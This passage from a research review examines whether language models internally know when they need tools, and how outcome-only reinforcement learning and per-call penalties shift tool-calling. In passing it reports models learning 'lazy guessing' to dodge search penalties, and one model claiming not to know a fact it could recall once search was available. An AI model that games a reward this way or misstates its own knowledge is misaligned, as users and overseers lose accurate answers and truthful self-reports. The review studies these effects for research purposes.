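| | Mismatch before | Mismatch with guided decoding | Mismatch if it never called |
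|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Guided decoding reduced mismatch by 35% to 77%. Because it makes every action follow the probe's prediction, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. The reduction therefore measures how much better the probe predicts tool need than the model's unguided actions do.

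On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell by 32 points, but never calling the calculator would have lowered it by about 27. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement on arithmetic depended much more on distinguishing questions that needed the calculator from those that didn't.

The tracing is also biased toward the conclusion that models know more than they act on. The researchers trained the probe on the need labels, so it was bound to match them fairly well, but the models' actions had not been trained to match them. A classifier that read only the questions could produce the same pattern if their wording revealed which ones were hard. The model's mistakes would then be counted as failures to act on knowledge that only the classifier had.

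The evidence that the action signal influences behaviour is stronger. Cheng and colleagues shifted the models' activations along the action direction on questions where the model had made the wrong choice. This reversed at least 94% of the choices in seven of eight tests, and 66% in the other, where Qwen3-8B had skipped searches it needed. They did not run the same test on the need direction, arguing that it would not be meaningful because no output faithfully shows what a model believes about its need. A narrower test could still check whether shifting activations along the need direction changes how often the model calls the tool. If it did, the model would be using at least part of that signal.

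### Do the models "already know"?

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper states that agents "already know" when to call tools, but a probe could predict failure equally well by detecting features that make a question hard for any model, such as long numbers in arithmetic. Nearly every small model can add 21 and 59, and most will sometimes get 867 × 671 wrong. When2Tool's hard knowledge questions often contain invented names, such as "Taskforce Nimbus-73". A probe that recognised long numbers and strange names would score well without detecting anything about the particular model.

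Sun and colleagues tested part of this objection. They trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B's activations to separate easy tasks from hard ones, ignoring whether the model had solved them. Steering the model with this probe gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the original probe. Labels based on whether the model solved each task therefore seem to help, though the difficulty probe did nearly as well. The difficulty probe was trained on 600 examples rather than 900, with none of medium difficulty, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not rule out surface cues.

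They also trained probes on three of the five single-step environments of each kind, and these steered models about as well as the original probes. But the test covered all five environments, including the three used in training. The six sets of search questions were a harder test, and the When2Tool probe's AUROC on them was 0.67 to 0.80. Probes trained separately on each set did better on four of the six, but their AUROC still ranged from 0.64 to 0.84.

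The weaker results on factual questions fit the surface-difficulty explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a long expression is visibly hard, whereas the wording of a TruthfulQA question gives little indication of whether a model will answer it correctly. If probes mainly detected the model's self-knowledge, we would have less reason to expect such a large difference between the two subjects.

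Other work suggests that activations represent general difficulty more clearly than a model's own chance of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes for both on the same activations. The probes predicted how hard people find the problems with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS, predictions of the model's success were less accurate at higher reasoning settings, perhaps because a long chain of reasoning can change the outcome after the probe is applied. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar difference, with correlations of 0.88 for competition problems rated by humans and 0.58 for school problems rated by language models' performance. However, the two sets contain different problems, and ratings based on models' performance may be noisier.

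Probes can detect more than individual words. Choo and colleagues trained them to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. They then tested the probes on misleading requests, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but also states the number of cables it lists, so no lookup is needed. The probes got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers given only the text. But the labels describe the request and are the same for every model, so these results don't show that a model knows whether it can do what the request involves.

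The same study shows how a trained probe can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On ordinary requests, the probes got all three labels right 92% to 95% of the time, while the models, given four examples, did so 54% to 69% of the time. Choo and colleagues describe the information the probes detected as "structured but silent". But a simple classifier based on word counts scored 83% without access to the models' activations. Like the probes, it had learned from 1,600 labelled examples, so much of the gap between the probes and the models may come from the extra training.

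### A missing threshold

Training also gives a probe a well-placed cut-off, which the model may lack. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered yes every time, yet a probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

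Most of that information had reached the model's output. The difference between the scores it gave to "YES" and "NO" ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but "YES" always scored higher, so the model's threshold for choosing between them was badly wrong. Moving the threshold to a value fitted to other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

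Needless tool calls could have the same cause. A model might give higher call probabilities to questions it can't answer, but have such a high baseline that it calls a tool for nearly every question. In a relevant test, Sun and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B without the probe, instead applying an adjustable cut-off to each of two output probabilities. One was the probability that the model would start its reply with a call, and the other was the probability that it would answer "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools.

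| Signal used to steer Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% | 0.76 |
| Probability of "No" when asked | 87.1% | 0.76 |
| Probability of starting with a call | 85.6% | 0.76 |

A better cut-off was therefore not enough to match the probe, which ranked the tasks more usefully. But asking the model directly came within about three points of the probe without any training on labelled tasks, so a direct question was enough to get much of the useful information.

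### Tests that compare models

Stronger evidence for self-knowledge would come from questions that one model can answer and another can't. A simple test is to train a probe on one model's labels and compare its predictions with another model's labels. If the probe did almost as well on the second model's labels, it would mostly be detecting difficulty that the two models share. The comparison has to concentrate on questions where the models differ, because their many shared successes and failures would otherwise hide any difference in the probe's accuracy.

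In a closely related test, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026, *Masked by Consensus*) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's activations could help predict whether another would answer correctly.

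On factual questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in a version of the comparison that also included a larger model's activations. It appeared after the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal from the model's attempt to recall the fact. On mathematics questions, there was no advantage at any depth.

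This makes it harder to interpret the strongest results on tool need as self-knowledge. Probes do best on arithmetic, where Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that success depends mostly on the problem. Probes for tool need are weaker on factual questions, where a model's activations seem to contain information specific to that model. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on trivia and also found only a small model-specific difference. However, Ashuach and colleagues used word problems and competition mathematics, so the same test on plain calculation could give a different result.

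Cheng and colleagues' data would suit such a test, because their four models fail on substantially different questions. Researchers could predict Qwen3-8B's need for a calculator from its own activations and from Llama-3.1-8B's, then compare the results on problems that only one of the two models reliably solves. Keeping the length and type of calculation fixed would show whether any advantage from using Qwen3-8B's own activations remained without these obvious cues. Researchers could also keep the list of tools fixed, because a probe might otherwise pick up cues unrelated to unaided accuracy. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that activations at the last input token change with the list of tools even when the request stays the same.

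Even a signal specific to the model could be wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examined probes for answer correctness. When the model misjudged its own answer, the probes' outputs often matched that judgement. If probes for tool need behave similarly, they may detect a real self-estimate, but one better described as the model's belief than as its knowledge.

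What a probe detects may not matter to a developer who only wants fewer needless tool calls, as long as the questions resemble those the probe was trained on. It matters more when the questions or the model change. For example, a probe that detects the length of numbers will keep flagging long multiplications even after the model learns to solve them through further training.

### Why choices can still follow stated estimates

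Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts mostly followed the probabilities the models stated. This can be true even though actions often depart from an internal signal of need, because a stated estimate differs from a probe's prediction. A model may act on its stated estimate without making good use of the information behind the probe's prediction.

Cheng and colleagues had models say whether they needed a tool before acting. On arithmetic, the models' answers were a poor guide to actual need, with an MCC of 0.07 to 0.23. But the models usually did what they had said, acting differently on 2% to 20% of the problems. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B always said it didn't need to search and never did, although it had failed at least once on 28% of the questions.

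Once a model has written "no", that word becomes context for the rest of its reply and makes a direct answer more likely. The same may have happened in the contract experiment. In ordinary tool use the model doesn't write an estimate first, so habit and the prompt's format can have more influence. A written statement doesn't guarantee consistency, though. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B went against its own answer 36% of the time.

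The two studies also define a bad decision differently. A model that called a tool whenever its estimated accuracy was below 99.9% could count as rational under Barkan and colleagues' fitted cut-offs, but would make many needless calls by Cheng and colleagues' fixed standard. But a different cut-off can't explain all the mismatches, because the same models often skipped necessary calls as well as making needless ones.

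Asking a model to estimate its chances of success before it acts may therefore make its actions match its statements more closely without improving its decisions. Llama-3.1-8B's consistency could have helped only if its stated answers had been more accurate.

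## What outcome-only reinforcement learning teaches about calling tools

A model's readiness to call tools and its estimates of its own reliability both come from training. The last stage of training often uses an outcome-only reward, which scores only the final answer. This reward seems to teach models whether a tool helps overall much more reliably than it teaches them which questions need one, although in theory it should teach them to recognise the questions they can't answer alone.

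GRPO samples its rollouts from the current model, so the reward reflects what that model can do, regardless of how hard people or other models find the question. A model that can tell which questions it answers well and which it answers badly can limit its tool calls to questions where they raise its score. It should then get more reward than a model with the same knowledge that can't tell them apart. In theory, training should therefore strengthen any internal signal that separates the two kinds of question.

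### The push towards calling

A short calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose that on a particular question the model calls the tool with probability π and otherwise answers directly. As before, p is its unaided accuracy, q is its accuracy with the tool and c is the penalty for a call. If a right answer earns 1, the expected reward is

π(q − c) + (1 − π)p

The model computes π from an internal score z, with π = σ(z), where σ is the function that converts a probe's total into a probability. A small rise in z raises π at the rate π(1 − π). The gradient of the expected reward with respect to z, which is the push that training gives towards calling, is therefore

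π(1 − π)(q − p − c)

The bracket is the decision rule again, so training makes calls more likely where they are worthwhile and less likely where they aren't. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the model calls half the time and about 0.01 when it calls 99% of the time, so a model that almost always picks the same option changes very slowly.

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression, without a cost term, for the rate at which tool use grows under an outcome-only reward. The derivation covers one question at a time and assumes that the probability of every possible rollout can change freely. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so what it learns on one affects the others.

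Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 0.4 on half of a model's questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, the average gradient toward calling is 0.1 × π(1 − π), where π is its probability of calling. It learns to call every time, which earns 0.1 more reward per question than never calling. A model that can tell them apart earns 0.2 more than never calling. If the tool instead raised accuracy by 0.01 on the second half, and calls carried no penalty, calling every time would be the best policy and telling the questions apart would add nothing. Training therefore rewards telling questions apart only when calling, after any penalty, raises expected reward on some questions and lowers it on others.

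### Why the reward may not teach selectivity

With an outcome-only reward, c is zero and the bracket becomes q − p. Zeng and colleagues base their theoretical explanation of tool overuse on this. They define an action's utility as the reward for a right answer minus a weighted penalty, and point out that standard training sets the weight to zero. Calling the tool is then the better choice if it improves accuracy at all, even by 0.0001, so overuse is "rational" for a model that isn't penalized for computation.

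This argument can explain calls that help very little, but not calls that do harm. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the interpreter made Qwen3-8B less accurate on its easiest problems. The bracket is negative for those problems even without a penalty for calling, so an outcome-only reward should discourage the calls. The argument also identifies the best policy, but training may never reach it, because a gain of 0.0001 gives a push of at most 0.000025, which is far too weak to have much effect on its own.

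GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens some of these weak pushes. For example, if the tool raises accuracy from 0.97 to 0.99 on one question and from 0.4 to 0.6 on another, and the model calls it half the time on both, the formula above makes the first push a tenth as strong as the second. With GRPO's division and groups of 16, it is about a fifth as strong.

On the easiest questions, training often doesn't push the model toward or away from calling a tool. If a model is right 98% of the time whether or not it calls, all 16 rollouts will be right in 72% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. On harder questions, the rollouts that called may succeed more often, and GRPO reinforces every token in them, including the one that starts the call. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, the habit of calling can spread to easy ones, where no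 reward counteracts it.

Such groups can make up much of the data. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a small model with a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. One of their methods, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and it discarded 60.7% of the groups. This makes training faster, but the remaining data still contains nothing about whether to call a tool on questions the model always gets right.

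In Xu and Wang's experiment, another training method raised the average number of tool calls from below one per rollout to about one. They interpret this as the model learning to call when a call is useful, but it could also be a fixed habit of checking the answer once. Their fine-tuning data added a confirming calculator call to solutions that were already correct, and in their sample transcript the trained model works out that (99 − 11) ÷ (48 − 46) is 44 before using the calculator to confirm it.

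A model that calls a tool nearly every time also produces little evidence about what it can do alone. At a call rate of 99%, only 15% of groups of 16 responses contain an answer made without a tool call, and at 99.9%, fewer than 2% do. If the model has meanwhile learned to answer some of these questions from memory, its rewards will rarely reflect that.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, observed both halves of this process in models learning to search. Under an outcome-only reward, rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50. In the same preliminary study, the share of questions a model could answer with search disabled rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The researchers measured this improvement in separate tests without search, because the rollouts of a model that always searches would not show it.

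In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results that bear on Wang and colleagues' claim that a model's own ability will stagnate if it can get answers from a tool during training. They trained two models on questions about images, with and without a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture, then tested them without the tool. Access to the tool during training made almost no difference to how well the models did alone. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% if it had trained with the tool and 64.4% if it hadn't, and Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%.

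*Tool-to-Self* (2026) even found some abilities that only training with tools had produced. It looked at questions where a tool could correct the model's answer and the necessary detail was still present in the model's own, lower-resolution view of the image. The model trained with tools could answer some of these unaided when a model trained without tools could not. The share of such questions peaked at about 19% and later fell to 14%.

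### Call counts during training

Zeng and colleagues' training curves are the best-known evidence that outcome-only rewards encourage tool overuse. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, allowing up to 16 calls per problem. They followed ReTool, a published recipe that fine-tunes a model on worked examples and then applies reinforcement learning. On AIME competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8 during training, and the smallest model's calls rose especially quickly.

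The trained models consistently made more tool calls than tool@1024, a ceiling meant to show whether their tool use was excessive. The ceiling is the maximum number of calls a model needed to reach a correct answer, averaged over problems. But it was calculated from each model before reinforcement learning. The trained models can solve problems that the earlier versions rarely or never solved, and those problems may need more calls, so exceeding the ceiling is weak evidence of waste.

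Results on the school-level problems in GSM8K are more convincing. The trained 7-billion-parameter model made 2.2 calls per problem and got 92.3% right. After further training with a small penalty for each call, it made 0.3 calls and got 92.4% right, so most of the earlier calls had been unnecessary.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that, on easy GSM8K problems, their four models trained with reinforcement learning on tool use made 65% more calls than the general open-weight models. ReTool-32B accounts for the whole difference. It made 3.09 calls per problem, while the other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the general models.

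Chen and colleagues followed individual questions as Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO to search Wikipedia. They took questions that the model had answered correctly at step 20 with no, one or two searches, and rechecked them at step 240. They sorted the later attempts into three categories: correct without extra searches, correct with more searches, and wrong. The number of searches had risen substantially in all three starting groups.

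In one example of harm from searching, the model searched for the date of Arline Burks Gant's death and found passages about Barbara Stoddard Burks. It treated the two as possibly the same person and gave a wrong answer, although it could answer correctly without searching.

Choosing questions this way exaggerates the change. A model that uses no search on one attempt will often use one on the next, even without further training, and some questions it got right once will come out wrong later by chance. The total number of searches per training batch avoids this problem, and it rose much less, from about 320 to just over 370 by step 300.

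Tang and colleagues measured a different kind of waste, searches made after the model had found enough evidence to answer. These rose to about half of all searches during outcome-only training. An outcome-only reward gives the model no reason to stop at that point unless further searching makes the answer worse.

### When training reduces calls

The same reward can also make a model almost stop calling tools. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of using two tools, one to zoom in on images and one to run code. The copies differed in how many calls each tool-using example contained. The researchers then trained all three identically with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. In the table, the call rate is the share of test questions on which the model made at least one call, and the tools' effect is accuracy with tools available minus accuracy without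 them.

| Calls in each tool-using example | Call rate, before → after | Accuracy with tools, before → after | Tools' effect in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% | −0.3 → 0.0 |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% | −14.7 → −2.9 |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% | −20.1 → −2.7 |

These results mostly fit the formula. The bracket was negative where tools did serious harm, and calls fell sharply. When tools made almost no difference, there was little pressure on the call rate in either direction, and it drifted up.

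The third model didn't become selective, though. It called tools on only 5.4% of questions, yet it still scored 2.7 points lower when they were available. If the calls caused the whole drop, the model must have chosen very badly when to make them. But the mere presence of the tools may have caused part of it, as with the withheld answers that Paturi and colleagues found.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the third model's examples contained too little reasoning before each call, so they trained another copy on the examples that had the most. After the same reinforcement learning, tools raised this copy's accuracy by 1.2 points. According to an AI judge, it used the results of its code correctly much more often (71% against 42% on one benchmark and 84% against 59% on another). But the judge considered its first call justified less often on the first benchmark and more often on the second.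 The examples with more reasoning improved how the model used its tools but did not consistently improve its decisions about when to use them.

Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing their image models at 21 points during outcome-only training, each time with and without the cropping tool. As training went on, calls led to fewer errors on questions the model could answer alone at the time. On questions it couldn't, calls became no more likely to produce a right answer, partly because the remaining questions were harder. Changes in the tool's effect made up less than a third of the total change they measured, and the rest came from the models improving without the tool.

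After training, Qwen2.5-VL also failed to make many necessary tool calls. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that the model failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed with the tool available. It made no call on 271 of them. The researchers inspected 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82. Outcome-only training can therefore end in serious underuse rather than overuse.

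Zeng and colleagues' results provide some evidence of greater selectivity. The table gives accuracy with the interpreter, followed by calls per problem. "Before" means the original model, so the changes include the effect of fine-tuning on worked examples.

| | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 60.7%, 1.5 | 10.4%, 1.4 | 2.9%, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 92.3%, 2.2 | 40.0%, 4.5 | 23.3%, 8.6 |
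| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 91.4%, 1.0 | 23.3%, 1.4 | 15.0%, 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after | 94.1%, 0.5 | 56.9%, 3.2 | 54.7%, 4.1 |

Before training, both models made about as many calls on school problems as on competition problems. Afterwards, both made many more calls on competition problems, and the larger model halved its calls on school problems. The argument for on-policy training predicts roughly this pattern. But competition problems have more steps and so more occasions to call, and a model can identify a competition problem without any information about its own abilities. The result also varies between training runs. ReTool-32B, trained with the same recipe, made 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem in the same tests.

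Search-R1, a widely used method that trains models to search with GRPO, also reduced the number of calls in some comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a prompted Qwen3-4B averaged 2.27 searches on questions that need one fact and 3.43 on those that need several. The version trained with Search-R1 averaged 1.41 and 3.16, and was much more accurate on both. The same paper reports that the number of calls rose during training, which is compatible with these decreases because they are relative to a prompted model, not to the start of the training run.

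The trained model still averaged more than one search on the simple questions, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.05 after the same training. The models may have learned to stop repeating searches without learning to answer from memory.

Tang and colleagues' results support this interpretation. They compared Search-R1 with a model fine-tuned on successful attempts, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. Search-R1 made fewer searches per question (1.25 compared with 1.56) but was less selective about when to search. It searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory, while the other model did so on 52.5%.

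*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents which reasoned longer and made fewer tool calls performed better than those which called tools quickly and often. More than 70% of the first group's calls succeeded. This is evidence that they used tools more carefully, but little evidence of whether they knew when they needed one, because a successful call can still be unnecessary.

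### A changed estimate or a greater readiness to call

When training makes a model call tools more often, the model may have started to underestimate what it can do alone. Or it may judge its ability as well as before but be more likely to call a tool at any given level of confidence. Call counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

To see why, suppose the model's internal score for calling is

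z = a + k(estimated accuracy with the tool − estimated unaided accuracy)

where a is its general readiness to call and k is how strongly it responds to the expected benefit. Let a be −0.5 and k be 10, and suppose the model estimates its accuracy at 0.95 with the tool and 0.90 without it. Then z is 0 and it calls half the time. If training lowers the estimate of unaided accuracy to 0.75, the call rate rises to 82%. If training leaves both estimates alone and raises a to 1, the call rate also rises to 82%. Counting calls on each question separately wouldn't help if all the estimates had fallen by the same amount.

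A model might also call a tool more often because it has correctly learned that it now uses the tool better. In that case, neither its estimate of its unaided ability nor its general readiness to call tools has changed, and the extra calls may be a good decision.

Hu and colleagues' three models provide indirect evidence that training changed their readiness to call tools. After training, their accuracies without tools were similar, at 67.7%, 70.6% and 68.9%, but their call rates were 75%, 21% and 5%. Self-estimates could explain this only if models of nearly equal ability estimated that ability very differently. It seems simpler to suppose that they learned different habits, or different expectations of how well their tool use would turn out.

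A model's statements about its own knowledge can also depend on whether it has a tool. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model asked which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. With search available, the model wrote that it wasn't familiar with the album and looked it up. Without search, it recalled that the group was Die Antwoord and described itself as fairly confident. One example proves little, but it shows how a habit of searching could lead a model to say it doesn't know something, even though a reader would naturally assume that it searched because it didn't know.

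*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's confidence during GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was giving nearly the same score to every answer.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains that a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a confident mistake scores no worse than a hesitant one.

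That experiment involved reasoning without tools. If training with tools also makes models more confident in their own answers, they should make fewer calls. Rising call counts would then mean that greater readiness to call, or higher expectations of the tool, outweighed the extra confidence. But confidence in a finished answer may differ from the estimate a model uses when it decides whether to call.

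A model's stated confidence can also stay the same while its success rate changes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a GRPO run on trivia questions in which the reward included a calibration term. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned, and Hathidara's training with a similar term did change a model's forecasts. Still, if stated confidence can stay fixed when the reward depends on it, it may well stay fixed when the reward doesn't.

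A self-estimate could therefore become wrong without changing. If a model's unaided accuracy on some questions rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training and its estimate stays at 0.5, it will underestimate itself and call tools too often. Training would then have failed to update the estimate rather than distorted it. This is a realistic possibility, especially for a model that has stopped trying to answer unaided, because the share of questions that Tang and colleagues' model could answer without search grew.

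No published study seems to have compared a model's estimates of its own need for tools before and after outcome-only training with tools. Sun and colleagues tested only models that had finished training, but their probes worked even on models that failed to make usable calls, so an internal signal may survive when behaviour goes wrong.

Researchers could settle the question by saving copies of a model throughout training and measuring three things in each: its accuracy on answers sampled with tools disabled, its own estimate of that accuracy, and how often it calls tools when they are available. They could get the estimate by asking the model for forecasts or by training a probe on its activations. If the estimates continued to match unaided accuracy while calls increased on every kind of question, the likely cause would be a greater readiness to call tools. If the estimates fell below unaided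 accuracy, comparing the copies would show whether the estimates had dropped or had failed to rise. Researchers would need to train a new probe for each copy, because training changes both the activations and which questions the model can answer without tools. They would also need to check that each probe was detecting more than the general difficulty of the questions.

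## Training methods that price calls or track the model's knowledge boundary

An outcome-only reward doesn't penalize tool calls, and in some experiments models make more of them as a result. The simplest remedy is to add a penalty for each call. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a right answer for each tool call, up to 16 calls. They started from models already trained with outcome-only rewards. They also doubled the number of rollouts per question to 32, so that each group was more likely to include a right answer with few calls.

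Across three sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7 (66.7%), and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 2.8 to 1.1 (60.7%). The smaller model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The paper reports that the larger model's accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but the scores it lists average to a gain of 0.6.

The smaller model cut its calls by 86% on the school problems in GSM8K, 49% on AIME 2024 and 71% on AIME 2025. The cut was largest on the easiest problems, which looks selective, but a model can recognise a school problem without any information about its own reliability. Its accuracy fell most on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 35.8%, though that test has only 30 problems.

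### How a small charge becomes a large one

GRPO can make a charge of 0.05 count as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, because it scores each rollout relative to its group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are right and half of them made one call. The rewards are 0.95 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the rollouts with a call score −1 and the others +1. Wrong and right answers get these same scores in a group where half the answers are wrong and calls carry no charge. A charge of 0.001 would have the same effect as 0.05, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the charge.

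This can train a model to avoid useful calls. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time without a tool and always right with one. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, a call gets a reward of 0.95 and a direct answer averages 0.80, so the model should call. In a group of eight with four calls and four direct answers, the scores depend on how many of the direct answers are wrong.

| Direct answers wrong, out of four | Probability | Average score of calls minus average score of direct answers |
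|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | +0.62 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +1.07 |
| 3 | 0.03 | +1.51 |
| 4 | 0.002 | +2.00 |

The average difference is −0.36, so training would discourage a call the model should make. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average difference would be +0.15, as the decision rule requires. Larger groups also help because they are more likely to contain at least one failure. In groups of 16, the average difference in this example would be about +0.14.

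Zeng and colleagues used DAPO. They report that its filter checks answers rather than rewards, so it discards groups in which every answer is correct, even when the penalty for calls has made the rewards unequal. In the example, this removes the first row of the table, and the average difference in the remaining groups is +0.78 in favour of calling. The filter also discards most groups on very easy questions, though larger groups are discarded less often. For a model that is right 98% of the time, going from 16 rollouts per group to 32 cuts the share of all-correct groups from 72% to 52%.

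Zeng and colleagues' comparison of group sizes doesn't establish that larger groups help. They varied the sampling temperature along with the group size, and the average number of calls stayed between 4.7 and 5.1 at every setting.

### Lost searches and lucky guesses

OTC-PO, a method from 2025, gives a correct answer a higher reward if the model made fewer tool calls. Chen and colleagues compared it with Search-R1, which rewards only the outcome. On questions that need several facts, OTC-PO cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 3.16 to 2.06 per question, but exact-match accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. On questions that need one fact, searches fell from 1.41 to 1.02 and accuracy hardly changed. As with Search-R1, the model had probably learned to stop repeating searches rather than to answer from memory.

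*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the 0.05 penalty with ordinary GRPO to two 3-billion-parameter models. Exact match was lower than with training on correctness alone, falling from 38.1% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5 and from 40.7% to 36.2% for Llama 3.2. When the Qwen model trained with the penalty chose not to search, its answer was right only 36% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty per search. Accuracy stayed below that of outcome-only training and collapsed at around step 250, while the number of searches dropped sharply. They say such a penalty can't distinguish restraint from "lazy guessing". A rollout that guesses correctly by luck earns the full reward, while one that looks up the answer earns slightly less, so the guess counts as the better choice when the two are compared within a group.

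Zeng and colleagues' models kept most of their accuracy under a similar penalty for tool calls. DAPO's filter may be part of the reason, but the models had also finished ordinary training before the penalty was introduced. Their tool was different too, because a model can often replace a Python interpreter with longer reasoning but can't work out a fact it never learned.

### Comparing rollouts with and without the tool

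A uniform charge applies equally to necessary and needless calls. Chen and colleagues' own method, AKBE, leaves the reward unchanged and instead checks what the current model can do alone. For each question in a training batch, it works like this:

1. The model answers 16 times with a Wikipedia search tool and 8 times without it.
2. The training program checks whether each set contains at least one right answer.
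3. It selects a rollout for the model to imitate, according to the table below.
4. It adds an imitation term to the usual GRPO loss, which uses only the rollouts with the tool.

| Any right answer with the tool? | Any right answer without it? | Rollout to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The right one with the fewest searches |
| Yes | Yes | A right one without the tool, chosen at random |
| No | Yes | A right one without the tool, chosen at random |
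| No | No | None |

The full loss is

total loss = GRPO loss − λ × Σ log π(y* | question)

where y* is the selected rollout, π is the probability the model gives it, and the sum covers the questions with a selected rollout. Lowering the loss makes those rollouts more likely. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.05, close to 1/16, so that one imitated rollout wouldn't outweigh the 16 that GRPO uses. Accuracy fell sharply when λ was above 0.2.

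Switching the tool off also gives the model direct answers to learn from when it would otherwise search every time. Even with the extra rollouts, each training step took 15% less time on average than with GRPO, because rollouts without searches are quick and the model gradually made fewer searches.

The next table gives exact match, followed by searches per question.

| | Qwen3-4B, several facts | Qwen3-4B, one fact | Qwen2.5-7B, several facts | Qwen2.5-7B, one fact |
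|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4%, 3.16 | 55.0%, 1.41 | 43.2%, 3.77 | 54.0%, 1.05 |
| OTC-PO | 41.3%, 2.06 | 54.9%, 1.02 | 40.7%, 1.56 | 53.9%, 1.00 |
| β-GRPO | 46.4%, 3.01 | 55.3%, 1.53 | 45.1%, 3.34 | 54.4%, 1.03 |
| AKBE, fixed examples | 45.8%, 2.45 | 55.1%, 1.22 | 44.2%, 2.68 | 54.1%, 1.01 |
| AKBE | 46.8%, 2.60 | 55.9%, 1.16 | 45.2%, 2.94 | 54.6%, 1.00 |

For Qwen3-4B, AKBE raised exact match by an average of 1.85 points over the seven question sets and cut searches by 18%. The gain on Bamboogle, a small set, was 4.8 points, and the average gain without it is 1.36.

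Much of the reduction in searches came from the model learning to search more efficiently, rather than learning when to answer from memory. In one test, Chen and colleagues kept only the imitated rollouts for questions that needed the tool. Searches on questions needing several facts still fell from 3.16 to 2.85, more than half of the full reduction. Replacing GRPO with DAPO, without any imitation, reduced searches to 2.61, almost exactly AKBE's figure. Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 1.00 searches on questions needing one fact, so it showed little sign of having learned to skip the search.

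But without the examples that show necessary searches, the model imitated only direct answers, and its exact match fell to 43.6%, below the score for ordinary GRPO.

AKBE uses a lenient test of what the model knows. Of the questions that passed, 37% early in training and 33% late in training were ones the model got right in fewer than four of eight attempts. AKBE trains the model to answer these questions from memory, even though it usually gets them wrong that way.

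### Does the boundary have to be tracked?

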